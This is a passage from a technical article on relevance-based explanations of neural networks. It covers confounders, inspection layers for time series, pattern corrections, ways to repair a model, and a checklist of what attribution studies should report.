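| Association alone; accuracy falls without the variable | A confounder or a real connection with the target | Which of these it is, unless data from another source are available |
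| Association alone; accuracy stays the same without the variable | Other inputs contain the same information | Whether they contain the same confounder |
| No association, alone or given the other inputs, but the output responds | The network fitted noise in the training data | Whether an association exists that is too weak or complex to detect |

The remedy depends on why the variable received relevance. If the score comes from the method, it calls for a different explanation. If the variable is half of a pair, it calls for different inputs, and if it is a confounder, it calls for a different model or better data. A suppressor may need no change if its relationship to the noise is stable.

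### Expressing the inputs in meaningful variables

For the model f = x₁ − x₂ at (4, 3), LRP-0 gives relevances of 4 and −3. Replacing x₁ with u = x₁ − x₂ and keeping x₂ changes the inputs to 1 and 3 and the model to f = u, so u receives all the relevance.

The physicist can train a new network on the new variables, as Gendreau-Distler and colleagues did with the difference between the angles. Alternatively, the physicist can keep the network and add a layer that computes the old inputs from the new ones, here x₁ = u + x₂. LRP-0 then divides the 4 on x₁ between u and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 3. The 3 passed to x₂ cancels the −3 it already had, leaving 1 for u and 0 for x₂.

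This cancellation depends on the rule. Under α1β0, x₁ starts with a relevance of 1 and x₂ with 0. The added layer splits the 1 into 0.25 for u and 0.75 for x₂, so the change of variables adds relevance to the unrelated variable instead of removing it.

The relevances also depend on the choice of variables. If the inputs are v = x₁ + x₂ and x₂, the same model is v − 2x₂, and the relevances are 7 and −6. An analyst who dislikes a variable's score can usually find a combination of variables that removes it. The analyst could even use the network's output as a variable, which would receive all the relevance and explain nothing. The analyst should therefore choose the new variables before computing any relevance, and take them from a symmetry or from quantities the field already uses.

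### Virtual inspection layers for time series

A single time point in a recording rarely means much, since the same sound could have started a moment earlier. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, add a layer that converts the signal to frequencies and another that converts it straight back, so the network's output doesn't change. LRP computes the relevance $R_n$ of each time point $x_n$ as usual and then goes one layer further. For a signal with $N$ points, in which frequency $k$ has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\theta_k$, the relevance of that frequency is

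$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_n \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \theta_k\Big)\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

(The published equation has a minus sign before the phase and omits the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$, but this version follows from the paper's inverse transform.) Each term is the part of $x_n$ that frequency $k$ contributes, multiplied by the relevance per unit of $x_n$. The formula combines the cosine and sine parts of a frequency, so readers don't have to interpret either one alone.

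For example, suppose a signal has two points, 3 and 1, and a model outputs their difference, 2. LRP-0 gives the points relevances of 3 and −1, or 1 and −1 per unit of signal. The signal is the sum of a constant part, (2, 2), and an alternating part, (1, −1). At these rates, the constant part receives 2 − 2 = 0 and the alternating part receives 1 + 1 = 2, as it should for a model that detects alternation.

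Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects which of four frequencies are present in an artificial signal. On average, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies, or 80% when the signal was noisy. A variant splits the signal into short windows to show when each frequency matters, but this blurs the frequencies. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, the share on the right frequencies dropped from 94% to 36%.

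They also trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every "zero" in the training data. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. Relevance over time was spread fairly evenly and revealed little of this, but relevance over frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

Their evidence about a heartbeat classifier is weaker. In 44.3% of test recordings, the highest relevance fell on frequency zero, which is the signal's mean, and they concluded that the network relied on the mean instead of the features a cardiologist would use. But the mean also depends on the recording's zero point, which is arbitrary. Moving the zero point adds a constant to the whole recording and changes only the frequency-zero component, so under LRP-0 it changes the relevance of the mean and of no other frequency. Padding could also be a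 cause. The preprocessing padded each heartbeat to 1.5 seconds, and if it used zeros, the mean would partly reflect the heartbeat's duration. Subtracting the mean from each recording and checking whether the predictions change would show whether the network depends on it.

An inspection layer adds almost no computation, but its formula requires relevance to be proportional to the input. If the w-squared rule assigns relevance to a time point with a value of zero, the formula can't pass that relevance on. *Explanation Space* (2024) criticises the inspection layer as needlessly complex. It also says the layer is limited to LRP, although Vielhaben and colleagues used it with Integrated Gradients and two other methods.

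The advantage over retraining is that the explanation still describes the original network. Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks to recognise a speaker's sex, one on raw sound (92% accuracy) and one on frequencies (98%). The correlation between the two networks' relevances over frequency was only 0.43, so a network retrained on better variables may rely on different evidence.

### Grouping correlated variables

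The total relevance of overlapping variables is more stable than their individual scores. In the earlier example of two equal inputs, two networks ranked them in opposite order, but the total was 2 both times.

Adding the scores takes no extra computation, but the total doesn't show which variable in the group matters. It can also hide large opposing scores. In the suppressor example, the scores add up to 4 − 3 = 1, while their absolute values add up to 7, so the user should report both numbers.

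Even ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and some of these groupings are likely to look convincing by chance. If the rule conserves relevance, a group that contains every variable receives relevance equal to the output. It is safer to fix the groups in advance, either by physical quantity or by a threshold for the correlation between variables.

### Correcting for the distribution of the data

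Pattern methods use the training data to remove a suppressor's score. For a linear model with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights:

$$\mathbf{a} = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}.$$

Each entry is the covariance between one input and the model's output. In the suppressor example, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, this gives

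$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 9\\ 9 & 9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unrelated variable x₂ gets exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues prove the same for the best classifier in their Gaussian model, whatever the correlation between the noise terms.

The drawback is that a pattern no longer describes only what the model computes. Suppose a third input is an exact copy of the signal but has a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output is 1, so it gets the same score as x₁ even though the model doesn't use it. A pattern also can't show that a confounder is misleading, because a watermark that varies with the output gets a high score.

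PatternAttribution extends the idea to deep networks by estimating a pattern for each neuron, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes weaknesses on nonlinear tasks with suppressors. That paper introduced PatternLocal (2025), which explains one prediction at a time. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, usually with LIME, and calls the linear model's output $\tilde{y}$. It then gives extra weight to training cases close to the input and computes

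$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

where λ is a constant that stabilises the result.

The paper derives a score of exactly zero for a suppressor in a nonlinear example, but the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset. Weighting cases by closeness changes these covariances. In the two-variable example with a normally distributed signal, a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 10 gives covariances of 0.92 for x₁ and −0.08 for x₂. With a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.34 and −0.31, so the suppressor is almost as prominent as in the original weights. A narrower neighbourhood makes the explanation more local but leaves less of the correlation that the correction relies on.

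On the nonlinear tasks of the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods. Simple edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved around on a smooth background. The results on MRI scans with artificial lesions depended on how the paper scored them. In this table, "distance" measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better in every column:

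| Method | Distance, all regions | Importance outside lesions, all regions | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal does worse than Integrated Gradients when the comparison includes every region. It has the smallest distance only when the comparison is limited to the highest scores, and even then most of the importance it assigns lies outside the lesions. The paper, which did not test LRP, argues that the limited comparison is more realistic, but its claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms other methods is too strong.

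PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input. Tuning it took 12 to 24 hours for each setting, while training a classifier took 10 to 15 minutes. The tuning also used the known answers, which a user with real data wouldn't have.

### Explaining through internal concepts

A variable's total score can combine several roles. Concept Relevance Propagation separates them by sending relevance only through chosen neurons or channels in a hidden layer (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). In the example network, x₂ receives −2 through h₁ and 1 through h₂, so its total of −1 combines a contribution against the output with a smaller one in favour of it.

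Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend this to any set of neurons in any layers. They treat the relevance of each path through the network like a probability that can be negative, with the relevances of all paths adding up to 1. In the worked network, the path from the output through h₁ to x₂ has a relevance of −2/4 = −0.5, and all the paths through h₁ have a total relevance of 0.5, so the conditional relevance of x₂ given h₁ is −0.5/0.5 = −1. Because the total is 1 in every layer, users can compare scores between layers. But a conditional score can become very large when the relevance of the neuron it is conditioned on is close to zero.

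For φ₁, the physicist could find the hidden neurons that carry most of its relevance and then shift every angle in the collision by the same amount. If the neurons' activations stay the same, the network uses φ₁ only relative to other angles.

The main drawback is having to work out what each neuron responds to. Users often name a neuron based on the inputs that activate it most, but the name may not fit other inputs. Blücher and colleagues had stronger evidence for their filters because they could write down matching formulas.

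### Repairing a model that relies on a confounder

If the checks point to a confounder, a better explanation won't help, because the network itself has to change. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to do this in April 2026:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. A group is a combination of class and confounder, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.
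- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it handles worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that represents the confounder and removes it from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher labels the results, and the network trains on the images whose correct label did not change.

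They made the task hard on purpose. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the rarest groups. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups for some of the datasets, when the true groups were known:

| Dataset and confounder | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
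| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer images, hospital colour (weaker confounding) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD, which Bender helped develop, was best in six of the nine settings, but it had the advantage of a teacher that Delzer and Bender trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to label the edited images, four for each original. DFR was at a disadvantage because it usually had only 32 images for retraining, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly.

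The other four methods require a group label for each image. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups by clustering heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, but got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. Even for the watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. With the labels from clustering, the accuracy of RR-ClArC on the faces was 57.0% instead of 68.7%. On the follicles, it was 68.8%, lower than before the repair.

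These experiments used only images. In a table of measurements, the simplest fix is to delete the meaningless column and retrain, but other columns may still reveal the confounder, as scanner settings can reveal a hospital. For the angles, a better fix is to rotate each training collision by a random amount, which removes any link between absolute direction and class but keeps the difference between the angles.

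Low relevance after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. RR-ClArC directly penalizes sensitivity to the confounder, so a low score may only show that the penalty worked on the training cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data, but LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations for it. The better test is accuracy on cases where relying on the confounder would give the wrong answer.

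### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their 2026 survey with a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. It covers the output, features, reference, method and tests. Its items don't name the propagation rule for each layer, which an LRP study also needs. Adapted to LRP, the main points are:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | The class score, difference between scores or physical quantity, with its unit |
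| Rules | The rule and its settings for every layer, and the treatment of biases, normalisation and products |
| Reference | The zero of each input, and whether all the zeros together form a possible state |
| Inputs and scaling | Units, standardisation, padding, groups and transforms |
| Display | Whether the scores are signed, absolute or percentages |
| Training | The number of networks trained, and how much the scores varied between them |
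| Tests | The conservation sum, at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness measure and one stability measure |
| Failures | Tests that failed, and known weaknesses that apply to the data |

The last item can be short. In Sarpong and Commey's credit model example, it is a note that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect.

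An LRP study should also list the rules, groups and transforms that were tried and dropped. If twenty independent wrong explanations each have a 10% chance of looking plausible, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Real versions overlap, so the figure would usually be lower, but readers need to know how many versions were tried to allow for this problem. Users can avoid much of the problem by fixing the variables, rules and tests before computing any relevance.
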